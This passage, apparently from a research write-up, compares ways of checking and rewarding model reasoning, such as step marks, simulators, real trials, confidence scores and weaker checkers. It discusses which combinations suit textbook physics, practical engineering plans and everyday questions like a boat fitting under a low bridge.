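| Step marks | Whether each step is right | Labels for steps, or a strong model to mark every attempt | Gains in physics, though not clearly from the reward | Only if the marker notices the missing fact | Could check a written plan, but not what happens |
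| Simulator | The outcome, within the physics it models | Building and correcting the scenes | Gains in mechanics | Only for situations that someone has built | Mixed transfer to real robots |
| Real trials | What actually happens | Time, supervision and damage | Rarely needed | Possible for simple experiments | The most direct check |
| Confidence score | Whether confidence matches accuracy | Known answers, and longer responses | Gains on mathematics and science questions | Some evidence from commonsense questions | Needs a record of outcomes |
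| Weaker checker | Whether a weaker model can tell right solutions from wrong ones | Repeated training of two models, and often some accuracy | Gains in school mathematics | Untested | Could make a plan easier to check, but not test it |

For textbook physics, combining the simulator, the confidence score and a process reward model looks most promising. The simulator can supply answers that are hard to reach with the wrong physics, and the confidence score is easy to add once those answers exist. The process reward model can guide the policy on problems it never solves. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that even a few known answers make step marks much safer. Nobody seems to have tried this combination on physics.

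For practical tasks, much depends on whether the check covers the likely failures. A simulator that models clamps and bending could catch the faults in the plans for the brass part, and a few real trials could show where the simulator is wrong. Sun and colleagues saw gains from training on videos, which suggests that recorded outcomes can also help, without a new trial for every attempt.

All of these checks are hardest to apply to everyday questions, because someone must already have thought of the relevant fact. For the boat owner who wants to fit under the low bridge, a simulator would show that throwing out the stone raises the roof, but only if whoever built the scene had given the boat a roof and measured its height. A process reward model could approve every step of an argument that a lighter boat is easier to steer, even though the argument never mentions the roof's height. A confidence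 score might work a little better, since a model that had often been wrong about such questions could learn to output low confidence, even if it couldn't identify what it had missed.
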